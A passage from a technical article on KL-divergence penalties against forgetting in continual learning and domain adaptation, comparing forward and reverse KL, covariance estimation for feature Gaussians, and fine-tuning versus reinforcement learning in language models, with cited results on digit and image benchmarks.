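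A probabilistic encoder learns its noise level from the data, so its last layer has to output twice as many numbers. At test time, the head averages its predictions over several sampled representations, but the much larger encoder runs only once. The noise itself appears to do little harm to accuracy. Without any alignment, Nguyen and colleagues' probabilistic network scored 1.7 points lower than the deterministic one on rotated digits and 1.0 point higher on a different set of digit tasks. But too few samples can ruin training. In the prompt method, which draws random prompts, training failed with one sample per input, while accuracy reached 61% with ten and 80% with twenty. An existing deterministic encoder also has no learned variances to use as an anchor, so the designer must either retrain it or choose a fixed variance, which turns the penalty back into squared error.

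### More features than scans

The other approach is to fit a Gaussian to a batch of ordinary feature vectors, which requires estimating their covariance matrix. *FeCAM* (Goswami, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a common image transformer with 768 features, for which the covariance matrix has 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 distinct entries. A batch of 64 scans varies in at most 63 directions around its mean, so the estimated variance is zero in the other 705 or more. The matrix is then singular (it has no inverse and its determinant is zero), and the Gaussian formula gives an infinite KL whichever distribution comes first.

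A large sample can still produce a nearly singular covariance matrix, because training often concentrates the variation in a few directions. Rypeść and colleagues found that the variance of a class in its widest direction was about 120,000 times the variance in its narrowest. If the largest variance is 1, a shift of 0.01 adds 6 nats to the penalty in the narrowest direction and 0.00005 nats in the widest. The penalty would then mostly restrict shifts in directions that may contain little besides noise. Adding a loss term that discourages this concentration reduced the ratio to about 84.

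Shrinkage makes the estimated covariance matrix invertible. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* does this by adding a fraction of the average variance, plus a tiny constant, to every diagonal entry. In the example above, adding 0.001 to each variance reduces the penalty for the narrow shift from 6 nats to 0.05. However, shrinkage makes the penalty less sensitive to real changes in narrow directions and gives the designer another setting to choose. *FeNeC* (2025) also uses shrinkage for classes with fewer samples than features.

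A diagonal covariance keeps only the 768 variances and ignores correlations. If two features with variance 1 were independent under the old encoder and have a correlation of 0.99 under the new one, the full reverse KL is 1.96 nats but the diagonal version is zero. Sampling error also remains. With 768 independent features and no drift, a batch of 64 gives a diagonal reverse KL of about 12 nats on average, because the batch's means and variances differ by chance from the true ones. A batch of 256 reduces this to about 3 nats.

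Published comparisons of these repairs use classifiers that assign an image to the nearest class Gaussian. They don't test KL penalties, but they are still informative because the classifiers invert the same matrices. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Goswami and colleagues had 500 images per class for 512 features. Final accuracy was 14.6% with the raw covariance matrices and 44.6% with shrinkage. It rose to 62.1% when they also made the features less skewed and rescaled each matrix to unit variances, compared with 55.2% for the best diagonal version. Rypeść and colleagues reported 41.1% with diagonal matrices and 46.1% with full ones. Correlations between features are therefore useful, but only when the matrix is estimated well enough.

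Reducing the number of features is often simpler. Rypeść and colleagues add a layer that compresses 512 features to 64, which leaves 2,080 covariance entries. They acknowledge that this can limit what the encoder represents. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) compresses the stored matrices by keeping only their main directions of variation. This saves space but leaves the matrices singular, so computing the KL divergence from them still requires shrinkage.

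### When the old data are gone

If the first hospital's scans will no longer be available, the designer can save their means and covariances before the new stage begins. Goswami and colleagues needed 106 MB to store these statistics for 100 classes, compared with 312 MB for a typical set of 2,000 stored images. But the saved statistics give only one of the two distributions in the KL. The other should be the old scans' distribution under the current encoder, which can't be computed without the scans. If new scans are used instead, the penalty has the same weakness as R_T, because it also penalises differences between the patients.

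Rypeść and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when saved parameters go out of date. Classification with stored Gaussians reached 46.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the method updated both means and covariances to follow the encoder. Accuracy was 42.9% when the covariances were not updated, and 24.6% when the means were not updated. The updates are estimates because they rely only on new images.

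If the old scans are no longer available, a generative model trained on them earlier, as in lifelong variational autoencoders, can produce synthetic scans to run through both encoders. The penalty then protects old abilities only as far as the synthetic scans resemble real ones, and it does not directly protect performance on a rare disease that the synthetic scans never show. Sampling feature vectors from the stored Gaussians takes less computation. However, these vectors enter the network after the encoder, so they can train the head but provide no gradient for the encoder.

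With a fixed reference distribution, training needs no old data or parameters. Vaish and colleagues use a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, and compute neither the KL divergence nor a covariance matrix. At each step, their method, SegReg, projects the features onto random directions and applies the Epps–Pulley test of normality to the resulting one-dimensional values. A second term pulls each feature vector towards the mean of its class in the current batch. The normality test has a weight of 0.05 and the class term has a weight of 0.95, so any benefit cannot be credited to the reference distribution alone.

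This anchor contains no information about what the old encoder learned. The reference Gaussian is unchanged by any rotation, so the encoder could rotate all its features without increasing either term, and an unchanged head would then produce wrong outputs. The class means do not prevent this, because the method recomputes them from each batch and they rotate with the features. In Vaish and colleagues' plots, the classes still kept similar relative positions from stage to stage. The loss function does not guarantee this, so it probably also depends on training starting from the previous weights and changing them only gradually.

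## What each direction of the divergence permits and forbids

Suppose half of a hospital's old scans lie in region A of feature space, half lie in region B, and none lie in region C. The table gives the KL divergence after two possible changes.

| New shares in A, B and C | Forward KL(old‖new) | Reverse KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (B lost) | infinite | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (C added) | ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 | infinite |

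The first row matches the earlier example of a feature that training switches off, and the second is the opposite case, where training switches a feature on. Forward KL penalises losing old features, while reverse KL penalises gaining new ones.

Each direction still gives a small penalty for the change it permits. If the new distribution drops a region that held a share a of the old points and keeps the proportions elsewhere, the reverse KL is −ln(1 − a). If it moves a share s of its points into a region that held no old points, again keeping the proportions elsewhere, the forward KL is −ln(1 − s).

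Both directions can penalise the loss of a rare disease only weakly. If hernia accounts for 1% of old scans and its region disappears, the reverse KL is only 0.01 nats, far below the sampling error of a small batch. The forward KL is infinite for a complete loss, but a fall from 1% to 0.01% gives only 0.04 nats, because hernia has a weight of only 1% in the average. Computing the KL separately for each disease and weighting the diseases equally would avoid this.

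With Gaussian tails, the divergences that were infinite become finite, and the penalty's coefficient determines whether the encoder can add a new region. For example, if the old distribution gives region C a probability of one in a million, adding C increases the reverse divergence by about 4 nats.

This reasoning assumes that the network has forgotten any region missing from the new distribution. But if the second hospital has no patients of type B, forward KL is infinite even though the network has forgotten nothing. Forward KL therefore suits anchoring on old inputs, and reverse KL suits aligning new scans with old ones.

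### Covering every cluster or settling on one

The best-known difference between the two directions appears when the new distribution cannot match the old one. Suppose the old features form two equal clusters at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the new distribution must be a single Gaussian.

| New Gaussian | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
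| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Forward KL is lowest for the wide Gaussian, which has the same mean and variance as the two clusters combined. It covers both clusters, but its peak is at 0, where there are almost no old points. Reverse KL is lowest for a narrow Gaussian on either cluster. A peak of a distribution is called a mode, so forward KL is called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". Both names describe compromises that a model has to make when it is too restricted to reproduce both clusters. A model that can reproduce both can bring either divergence to zero.

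Nguyen and colleagues argue that reverse KL's mode-seeking is an advantage in domain alignment. In their example, the old images show buildings in the cities and countryside of one country, and the new images show only cities in another. Under reverse KL, the encoder can map the new images to the old city cluster alone. The penalty also discourages it from placing them between the two old clusters, where the head was not trained.

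Adding a small forward term nevertheless gave the best results. Averaged over five rotations of handwritten digits, accuracy was 83.5% with reverse KL alone and 86.4% with both terms. Most of the gain came from the two largest rotations, where accuracy rose from 68.8% to 75.5% and from 62.3% to 68.1%. Larger forward weights could reduce accuracy.

The choice of direction also matters when a probabilistic encoder changes the spread of a single scan's Gaussian. If the encoder keeps the mean and halves the standard deviation, the reverse KL is 0.32 nats and the forward KL is 0.81. If it doubles the standard deviation, the two values swap. For a tenfold reduction, the reverse KL is 1.8 nats and the forward KL is 47, so a forward penalty strongly discourages the encoder from becoming more certain about old inputs.

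### Which direction published penalties use

Published penalties use both directions of the divergence and apply them to different distributions. *Lifelong Generative Modeling* (Ramapuram, Gregorova and Kalousis, 2017) trains a variational autoencoder on one set of images after another. This model combines a probabilistic encoder with a decoder that turns representations back into images. A frozen copy of the earlier model, the teacher, generates images like the old ones, and a penalty keeps the new encoder's distribution for each generated image close to the teacher's. The paper's general formula for penalties that tie a new model's distributions to an earlier model's puts the new model first in the divergence.

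Both directions have also been used to penalise changes in language models' outputs. Reinforcement learning often includes a reference penalty, which keeps the model's answers close to those of the initial model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, write this penalty as KL(current model‖initial model). Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested a penalty in the opposite direction while training a model to reproduce given answers.

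| Penalty | Distributions compared | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| R_T (Vaish and colleagues) | Representations at successive stages | Reverse |
| Lifelong autoencoder (Ramapuram and colleagues) | Per-input representations of generated images | Reverse, in their general formula |
| Domain alignment (Nguyen and colleagues) | Representations of two data sets under one encoder | Reverse, plus a small forward term |
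| Probabilistic prompts (*Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning*) | Prompts at successive training steps | Forward |
| Reference penalty (Chen and colleagues) | Outputs of a language model | Reverse |
| Penalty towards the base model (Zhu and colleagues) | Outputs of a language model | Forward |

Convenience explains some of these choices. Estimating a reverse KL requires samples from the current model and their probabilities under both models, while estimating a forward KL requires samples from the old distribution or a formula for it. Reinforcement learning already generates answers with the current model, so using the reverse direction takes little extra work. The drawback is that if the model has stopped producing a behaviour, that behaviour will not appear in the samples.

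### When the divergence is itself the training objective

KL divergence also appears in discussions of forgetting as a description of the main objective. In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce given answers. If the answers y come from a target distribution, the loss is

−Σ target(y) ln model(y) = KL(target‖model) + entropy of the target

The entropy does not depend on the model, so minimising this loss minimises KL(target‖model).

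In reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers, and a reward function r scores them. With a reference penalty of weight β, training maximises

average reward − β KL(model‖initial model)

This amounts to minimising KL(model‖target) for the target

target(y) = initial model(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Chen and colleagues call these objectives "forward" and "reverse" KL, but they compare the model with a target distribution instead of the old one. KL(target‖model) penalises a model for missing part of the target. The target may contain no old behaviour, so this penalty need not preserve any.

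Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning made language models forget more than reinforcement learning did, the opposite of what we would expect if mode-covering objectives preserved old behaviour. They used a simulation with one-dimensional Gaussians to look for an explanation.

### The simulations and their targets

The simulation represents old behaviour as a Gaussian with mean −3 and standard deviation 1, and new behaviour as one with mean 3.5 and standard deviation 0.7. The ideal mixture gives the old mode a weight of 0.75 and the new mode 0.25. Chen and colleagues measured retention as the area shared by the model's density and the old part of the mixture, divided by 0.75. They measured learning in the same way for the new part. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

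One version of the model was a single Gaussian that started near the old mode, at −3.2. The other had two components, an old one at −3.5 with a weight of 0.75 and a new one at 0.5 with a weight of 0.25. Training stopped when the overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, or after 1,000 steps at most.

| Model | Old overlap lost with KL(target‖model) | Old overlap lost with KL(model‖target) |
|---|---|---|
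| One Gaussian | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Two Gaussians | 0.12 | Little; the old mode stays largely intact |

If the model is a single Gaussian, the mode-covering objective, KL(target‖model), stretches it and leaves more of it over the old mode, which fits the usual intuition that mode-covering limits forgetting. If the model has two Gaussians, minimising KL(model‖target) can move the new component and leave the old one where it is. Chen and colleagues argue that the two-Gaussian case is closer to a language model, which has many modes.

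However, the interpretation of these results depends on the target used in each run. The appendix gives the full mixture as the target, but the main text states that the training data for KL(target‖model) came from the new mode alone. The results support the main text. A single Gaussian trained on samples from the full mixture would settle at a mean of −1.4 and a standard deviation of 3.0, where its overlap with the new mode is only 0.41, so that overlap could not have risen by 0.9. A model with two Gaussians could match the full mixture exactly, so training on the mixture should not reduce its overlap with the old mode.

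For KL(model‖target), the evidence about which target was used differs between the one-Gaussian and two-Gaussian versions. If the target is the mixture, a single Gaussian has a KL of 0.29 nats (−ln 0.75) on the old mode and 1.39 nats on the new one, so it would stay on the old mode, where it started. The reported gain therefore suggests that the target was the new mode alone. But exact gradient steps towards that target would remove nearly all of the overlap with the old mode, so the figure of 0.70 remains hard to explain. With two Gaussians, a target consisting only of the new mode would pull the old component towards it too, but that component stayed in place, which fits the mixture as target.

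The comparison with two Gaussians therefore probably changed the target as well as the direction. It also changed the learning rate, using 0.15 and 0.01 for KL(target‖model) but only 0.01 for KL(model‖target). At 0.01, the model trained with KL(target‖model) did not learn the new mode, so the forgetting occurred at 0.15, fifteen times the learning rate used for the other objective.

Distance also limits the advantage of KL(model‖target). When Chen and colleagues placed the new mode 4 to 6 units from the model's new component, training with this objective began to cause forgetting too.

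### Why new data alone empty the old mode

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse the same kind of mixture mathematically. Let the model be

model = w × old component + (1 − w) × new component

where w is the weight of the old mode. Suppose first that the two components do not overlap. Wherever new data occur, the model's density is then (1 − w) times that of its new component. Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

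KL(new data‖model) = ln( 1/(1 − w) ) + KL(new data‖new component)

The logarithm is 1.39 when w = 0.75, 0.69 when w = 0.5, and zero only when w = 0. Training on new data therefore pushes w to zero, even if the model's old component is a perfect copy of the old distribution. Any probability assigned to old behaviour is unavailable for the new data, and nothing in the loss function offsets this.

The result also holds when the components overlap, provided they are not identical. If a parameter φ sets the weight through w = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)), the gradient of the loss with respect to φ is

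w − (average probability, over new data, that a point came from the old component)

When the modes are well separated, the average is close to zero, so the gradient is close to w. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that the gradient is positive for every w between 0 and 1, so gradient descent with small enough steps always lowers w.

The decline slows as the weight w shrinks. Without overlap, w changes at a rate of −w²(1 − w) per unit of training time, so it takes about 3 units to fall from 0.75 to 0.375 but about 100 units to fall from 0.01 to 0.005. A run that stops early can therefore keep a good part of the old mode, even though its objective doesn't favour keeping any of it. This may be why the two-Gaussian model in the simulation lost only 0.12.

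Replay changes the optimum because it changes the data. If a share λ of the training examples is old (λ is no longer the coefficient of a penalty here), the part of the loss that depends on w becomes

λ ln(λ/w) + (1 − λ) ln( (1 − λ)/(1 − w) )

Its derivative is −λ/w + (1 − λ)/(1 − w), which is zero when w = λ. If 5% of the examples are old, the best weight for the old mode is therefore 5%, whatever its weight was before.

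The training data has to include old examples. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also consider training on new data alone while mixing a share λ of the old distribution into the model's output. The learned weight w still goes to zero, so the only old behaviour left is the share λ that the designer added.

These weights describe how a model divides its answers when old and new behaviour compete on the same input. If old and new inputs are easy to tell apart, a network can in principle keep its old answers for old inputs while learning new answers for new ones, so a 5% replay share need not mean it retains 5% of its old ability.

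### The same target in either direction

Suppose now that the target contains a share α of old behaviour. Without overlap, and with correct components, the objective in the other direction is

KL(model‖target) = w ln(w/α) + (1 − w) ln( (1 − w)/(1 − α) )

This divergence is lowest when w = α, so the model keeps the right amount of old behaviour. But this target already contains the old behaviour, unlike a target made only of new data. A fair comparison of the two directions uses the same target for both.

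| Target | Best w under KL(target‖model) | Best w under KL(model‖target) |
|---|---|---|
| New mode alone | 0 | 0 |
| Share α old, the rest new | α | α |

All four entries follow because the model can match either target exactly and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. When the target is new behaviour alone, KL(model‖target) penalises keeping the old mode even more heavily than KL(target‖model) does. If the modes are 6 standard deviations apart and w = 0.5, KL(model‖target) is 8.3 nats and KL(target‖model) is 0.69. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan contrast them, therefore differ in target as well as direction.

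Whether the target in reinforcement learning really contains old behaviour depends on the reward. From the formula for that target,

old : new in the target = old : new in the initial model × exp( (r_old − r_new)/β )

If both behaviours get the same reward, their proportions do not change. Suppose instead that only the new behaviour is rewarded, with a reward of 1. With β = 0.05, the value in Chen and colleagues' language-model runs, the odds of the old behaviour shrink by a factor of about 500 million, so an initial share of 75% falls to practically zero. With β = 1, the share would still be 52%. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find a similar limit for TTT-Discover, a method that favours high-reward answers. If its KL anchor is too weak, all the weight can move to the mode with the higher reward.

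The reference penalty preserves the relative probabilities of answers with equal rewards, but a large enough reward overrides it, so it does not guarantee retention in general. The mixture also leaves out most of what a language model can forget, because many old abilities involve prompts that the new task never includes.

### A sum and a product

The two directions do produce different compromises when they act as penalties. Consider a model flexible enough to represent any distribution. If it minimises KL(new data‖model) + λ KL(old‖model), where λ is again the penalty's coefficient, the solution is a weighted sum:

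model = (new data + λ × old) / (1 + λ)

A forward penalty with coefficient λ has the same effect as replay in which old data makes up λ/(1 + λ) of the training mix. Under this penalty, new behaviour can appear where the old distribution had no mass, and some old behaviour always remains.

Combining a reverse KL penalty with a reward gives the product above, the initial model's probability multiplied by a function of the reward. The reverse direction therefore forbids any answer that had zero probability under the initial model, however high its reward, but permits the loss of anything the reward discourages.

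A forward penalty leaves room for new outputs, but Zhu and colleagues show that it can also obstruct learning by taking probability away from the new answer. They trained a small language model on questions about recent news and penalised KL(base model‖current model) at each token (a word or part of a word) of the correct answers. Where the base model gives the correct token almost no probability, the training loss plus λ times the penalty is lowest when the trained model gives that token a probability of about 0.91 for λ = 0.1, 0.77 for λ = 0.3 and 0.5 for λ = 1. In the experiment, λ = 0.1 made little difference, while values of 0.3 or more reduced accuracy on the news questions well below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

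Representation penalties do not follow these formulas exactly, because the task loss depends on labels and does not specify a target distribution for the features. But the basic asymmetry is the same. A forward penalty can allow a separate cluster for a new disease if the old clusters remain, while a reverse penalty cannot.

### How far an old mode moves

A model can forget in another way, by keeping the old mode's weight but shifting its position. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan calculate the force on an old component that is already correct when training minimises KL(model‖target) for a target that includes the old mode. In one dimension, with standard deviations of 1, the gradient with respect to the old mean is

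w × [ ε_model × (model's new mean − old mean) − ε_target × (true new mean − old mean) ]

Here ε_model is the average probability that the model attributes an old-mode point to its new component, and ε_target is the same quantity for the target. Points that clearly belong to the old mode contribute no net gradient to it, so the gradient comes entirely from confusion between the two modes.

This confusion becomes rare very quickly as the modes move apart. For two Gaussians whose means are δ standard deviations apart,

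ε_model ≤ ½ √( (1 − w)/w ) × exp(−δ²/8)

With equal weights, the limit is 0.30 when δ = 2, 0.07 when δ = 4 and 0.006 when δ = 6. For ε_model, the relevant distance is between the old mode and the model's current new component. A new component that starts close to the old mode can therefore disturb it, even if it ends far away.

This protection does not require a particular direction of the divergence either. When the old and new components do not overlap at all and the old one is correct, neither objective moves the old component if the target is the mixture. Under KL(target‖model), the old component hardly moves even when the target is the new data alone, although its weight collapses.

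The analysis also gives each component its own mean, which training can adjust separately. In a neural network, the same weights produce old and new outputs, so a change that improves the new ones can shift the old ones even when the modes are far apart. The exponential bound covers the pressure from the objective but not this interference through shared weights.

Training with KL(model‖target) has a further weakness when batches are small. If the old mode's weight has fallen to 1%, a batch of 64 samples from the model contains no old examples 53% of the time, and the update is then computed as if the old behaviour did not exist. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan propose mixing some old samples into each batch and reweighting all samples to keep the average gradient the same. With 5% old samples, the chance of a batch with no old examples falls to 2%, and no sample's weight exceeds 1.05.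 Replay here makes individual updates more reliable without changing the optimum.

A reverse penalty on representations can fail in the same way. Its estimate uses points from the new distribution, so if the current batch contains no scan near an old cluster, it carries almost no information about that cluster. A forward penalty on stored old features does not depend on the batch including such a scan.

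### Which direction learns new material better

Zhu and colleagues compared the two directions in self-distillation, where a language model learns from a copy of itself. The copy, or teacher, receives the question and the correct answer, while the student receives only the question. At each token of the correct answer, training moves the student's next-token prediction closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights slowly move toward the student's.

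The experiments measured a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two new tasks after training. LiveNews contains questions about events later than the model's original training data, and Tooluse requires correct calls to software tools.

| Objective | LiveNews | Tooluse |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.50% | 34.02% |
| KL(teacher‖student) | 38.00% | 66.30% |
| KL(student‖teacher) | 11.00% | 55.67% |

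This ablation measures learning but reports no old-task scores for the KL(student‖teacher) version, so it cannot show which direction leads to less forgetting.

The gradients may explain why the gap is larger for unfamiliar facts. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.55 while the student gives it 0.001. The gradient with respect to the student's score for that token has a size of 0.55 under KL(teacher‖student) but only 0.007 under KL(student‖teacher), because the latter weights each token by the student's own probability. If the student starts at 0.10, the sizes are 0.45 and 0.22. On Tooluse, 0.10 and 0.55 were the average probabilities that the initial model and the teacher gave the correct token at positions where the teacher was not confident of it. A student that already knows part of the task can therefore learn with either direction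 of the divergence, but one that gives the correct answer almost no probability receives very little signal from KL(student‖teacher).

Zhu and colleagues also compared two sources of training text while keeping the direction fixed at KL(teacher‖student). In SDFT, an earlier self-distillation method, the student generates its own answer and matches the teacher along it, so the data are on-policy. The alternative followed the correct answers instead. On Tooluse, SDFT scored lower than the alternative (55.67% against 66.30%) but kept a higher average on five general benchmarks (61.68% against 59.72%, down from 64.39% before training). On LiveNews, SDFT learned far less (10.25% against 38.00%) and again had the higher benchmark average (59.73% against 57.90%). The source of the training text can therefore affect retention when the direction stays the same, although the higher average on LiveNews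 may simply reflect how little the model had learned.

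## Aligning new data with old data in one representation space

Alignment means training one encoder on old and new data so that the two sets of representations have similar distributions. A head that works on one set should then work on the other, if similar representations have the same labels in both. Nguyen and colleagues derived a KL penalty for this purpose from a bound on the loss. Their experiments tested how well a classifier adapts to new data, so most of the evidence on forgetting comes from later methods that replace the KL divergence with something else.

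### How the bound arises

Suppose the old domain has labels and the new one has none. The head assigns probability p̂(y|z) to label y, and the loss on one example is −ln p̂(y|z), which never exceeds M. The proof has four steps.

1. The network's prediction for a scan averages the head's probabilities over random draws of z. The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, so the loss on new data is at most the average of −ln p̂(y|z) over new pairs (z, y).
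2. That average equals the same average over old pairs plus a correction, the integral of loss × (new density − old density).
3. Where the new density is the lower of the two, the correction is negative or zero, and leaving that region out can only raise the total. Everywhere else the loss is at most M. The correction is therefore at most M × TV, where TV, the total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.
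4. Pinsker's inequality states that TV ≤ √(KL/2).

The KL here compares pairs (z, y). Splitting it into a part for z and a part for y given z gives the bound stated earlier:

loss on new ≤ loss on old + (M/√2) × √( KL(new‖old) for z + average KL(new‖old) for y given z )

If M = 3 and the two KL terms add up to 0.02 nats, the new loss exceeds the old one by at most 2.12 × 0.141, or 0.30.

A designer can enforce the limit M by adjusting the head's output so that no class gets a probability below e^(−M), which is about 0.05 for M = 3. With ten classes, this caps the highest possible probability at 0.55, so even a confident, correct prediction has a loss of 0.60. With twenty classes, every class would always get about 0.05.

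The bound becomes uninformative at only 2 nats, where the permitted gap reaches M, the largest possible loss. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) adds a second limit, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), which stays below 1 for any finite KL but still permits a gap of 0.93M at 2 nats.

### Exchanging the domains

Continual learning usually has labels for the new scans and needs a limit on the loss for the old ones. The proof works equally well with the two domains exchanged:

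loss on old ≤ loss on new + (M/√2) × √( KL(old‖new) for z + average KL(old‖new) for y given z )

The forward KL therefore limits the loss on old data after training on new data. It is large when old scans have representations that new scans rarely have, so the head gets little training on them.

The reverse KL also limits the gap when the loss is bounded, because total variation is the same in both directions. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* uses whichever KL is smaller. Suppose pneumonia falls from half of the scans to a tenth and nothing else changes. The forward KL then limits the gap to 0.51M and the reverse KL limits it to 0.43M, so the reverse KL gives the better guarantee for old data.

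The difference matters more when one of the two KLs is infinite. If the new data contain both old diseases and a third, all equally common and in separate regions, only the forward KL is finite, and it limits the gap to 0.45M. If the new data lack one of the two old diseases, only the reverse KL is finite, and it limits the gap to 0.59M. The exchanged bound therefore supports a forward penalty when new classes arrive, but it does not show that forgetting in general depends on the forward KL.

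Both distributions in the bound come from the current encoder, so a penalty based on it needs the old scans, though not their labels.

### What keeps the label term small

The penalty reduces only the KL for z. The KL for y given z also depends on the encoder, and it could grow while the other term shrinks. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed the corresponding KL for y given the raw input x, which is zero if the labelling rule has not changed. The proof needs three conditions:

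- On the labelled domain, z retains all the information about the label that x contains.
- Averaging the label probabilities over the possible z for a scan gives the true label probabilities for that scan.
- No pair (x, y) is more than N times as likely in the unlabelled domain as in the labelled one, for some finite N.

In the counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, perfectly aligned features carry opposite labels. This example violates the last condition because the two domains share no inputs.

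The theorem allows N to be arbitrarily large only because it assumes that z loses no information. If z loses ε nats of information about the label, the same proof allows an extra Nε nats. With ε = 0.01 and N = 1,000, that is 10 nats, five times the level at which the bound stops being informative. Images from two scanners differ slightly in a great many pixels, so N is probably far larger than 1,000.

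*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* also questions whether ordinary training satisfies the first condition. A large network can lower its training loss by memorising labels in its weights, without making z more informative. One of the paper's remedies is to penalise the size of the gradient, which limits how far the weights move from their starting point.

### Results on digits, renderings and photographs

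Nguyen and colleagues compared their penalty with four other ways of matching the two distributions. DANN trains a second network to tell old features from new ones, and trains the encoder to produce features that this network can't tell apart. MMD compares the samples through kernel functions, CORAL compares only means and covariances, and WD uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The table gives average percentage accuracy on the new domain.

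| Method | Rotated digits | Digit collections | VisDA17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 58.4 | 64.6 | 39.1 |
| CORAL | 58.7 | 80.2 | 39.5 |
| WD | 64.6 | 72.3 | 38.9 |
| DANN | 61.3 | 84.3 | 57.7 |
| MMD | 68.6 | 89.7 | 62.8 |
| KL | 86.4 | 96.0 | 70.6 |

In the first test, the network had labels for upright digits and had to classify digits rotated by 15 to 75 degrees. The second test used three transfers between collections of digit images, and the third used one from renderings of 3D models to real photographs in 12 classes. The KL penalty helped most when the domains differed most. It raised accuracy from 97.5% to 97.8% on digits rotated by 15 degrees, and from 22.3% to 68.1% on those rotated by 75 degrees.

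Alignment can also lower accuracy. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the KL penalty raised average accuracy from 60.6% to 69.1% but lowered it on three of the twelve transfers. All three involved sketches. In the worst case, transfer from sketches to photographs, accuracy fell from 49.3% to 39.1%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that sketches, which have no colour, differ most from the other images.

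The KL results in the table include the small forward term discussed earlier. Without it, accuracy was 95.1% on the digit collections and 67.8% on VisDA17. Nguyen and colleagues found that a very small weight on this term, or none, often worked best. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, see more benefit in using both directions. They estimate the divergence with an auxiliary classifier and tune a separate weight for each direction. On Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects, accuracy was 90.1% with both directions, 89.8% with one, and 85.3% with the method of Nguyen and colleagues. On the harder Office-Home set, it was 70.2% with both directions and 69.4% with one.

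The gradient penalty from *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* raised average accuracy on rotated digits from 86.4% to 91.2%. Some of this gain may come from model selection, because the paper chose its models by their accuracy on labelled images from the rotated domains, whereas Nguyen and colleagues report using no such labels.

None of these experiments measured forgetting. Every training step included a batch of labelled old data, which amounts to full replay, and the published accuracies are for the new domain only. They show that a KL penalty can transfer a skill to new data, but not whether it would preserve the skill on old data once those data were no longer available.

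### Alignment over a sequence of domains

Later methods apply alignment when the old data are mostly unavailable. In *Continuous Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Stabilized Representations and Experience Replay* (Rostami, 2024), a network first learns from one labelled domain and then adapts to a series of unlabelled ones. After the first stage, the method fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and stores the resulting mixture. In each later stage, it draws artificial feature vectors from the mixture and keeps those that the head classifies confidently. The head trains on these vectors, and the encoder trains to give the features of new images the same distribution.

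Rostami measures the difference between the distributions with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages the Wasserstein distance over one-dimensional projections. Unlike the KL divergence, this distance still provides a useful gradient when the two distributions do not overlap.

This alignment does not prevent forgetting by itself, as Rostami acknowledges. The stored mixture describes old images as the old encoder represented them. Training moves the new images' features towards that mixture, but the old images' features can still move away from it. Rostami therefore also stores the images closest to each class mean and replays them. In the digit experiments, the memory held ten images per class from each domain.

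Rostami proves a bound on the error for an earlier domain. The bound includes the sum of the Wasserstein distances between successive stored mixtures, which resembles R_T, the sum of KL terms from stage to stage. Unlike the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so its sum limits the total drift. In the earlier example of ten moves of length 1 in the same direction, the Wasserstein distances add up to 10, which is also the distance between start and finish, whereas the KL terms add up to only a tenth of the KL divergence between start and finish.

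The bound is still far too loose to explain why the method might work. It raises each distance to the power 1/(2(d + 1)), where d is the number of dimensions. With 64 dimensions the exponent is 1/130, so a distance of 0.01 contributes 0.97 times a constant. To halve that contribution, training would have to shrink the distance by a factor of 2¹³⁰.

Rostami tracks accuracy on earlier domains as training moves through the sequence, but compares the method with other adaptation methods using one old and one new domain, and reports accuracy only on the new one. A related method for image segmentation, *Online Continual Domain Adaptation for Semantic Image Segmentation Using Internal Representations* (2024), also replaces the missing old data with Gaussian mixtures, one for each semantic class.

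Shen, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Domain Adversarial Adaptation via Double-Head Discriminators*, study adversarial alignment when only a few old images remain. Methods such as DANN then estimate the difference between the domains badly, because the discriminator sees too few old examples. They therefore train an additional discriminator on the old domain while its data are still available and keep it for later stages. They report gains of more than 2% on all the new-domain tasks and much less forgetting of the old domain.

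Shi and Wang also keep a small memory of old data. They show that several existing methods minimise special cases of one error bound, each with fixed coefficients, and they let training adjust the coefficients instead. Their method outperformed earlier ones on synthetic and real sequences of domains. Experiments with the methods discussed here give better evidence on retention than the original KL experiments, but the methods all combine alignment with other defences against forgetting, and none uses the KL estimator of Nguyen and colleagues.

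### A fixed Gaussian as the common target

SegReg, by Vaish and colleagues, pulls the features at every stage towards the same Gaussian, so it does not need to compare old data with new data. If the features at each stage stay close to this Gaussian, their overall distributions must also stay close to one another.

The normality test that it uses in place of a KL estimate comes from *LeJEPA* (2025), a method for learning features without labels. For each random direction a, the test computes the characteristic function of the projected features:

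φ_a(ω) = (1/N) × Σ e^(iω a·z_j), summed over the N feature vectors in the batch

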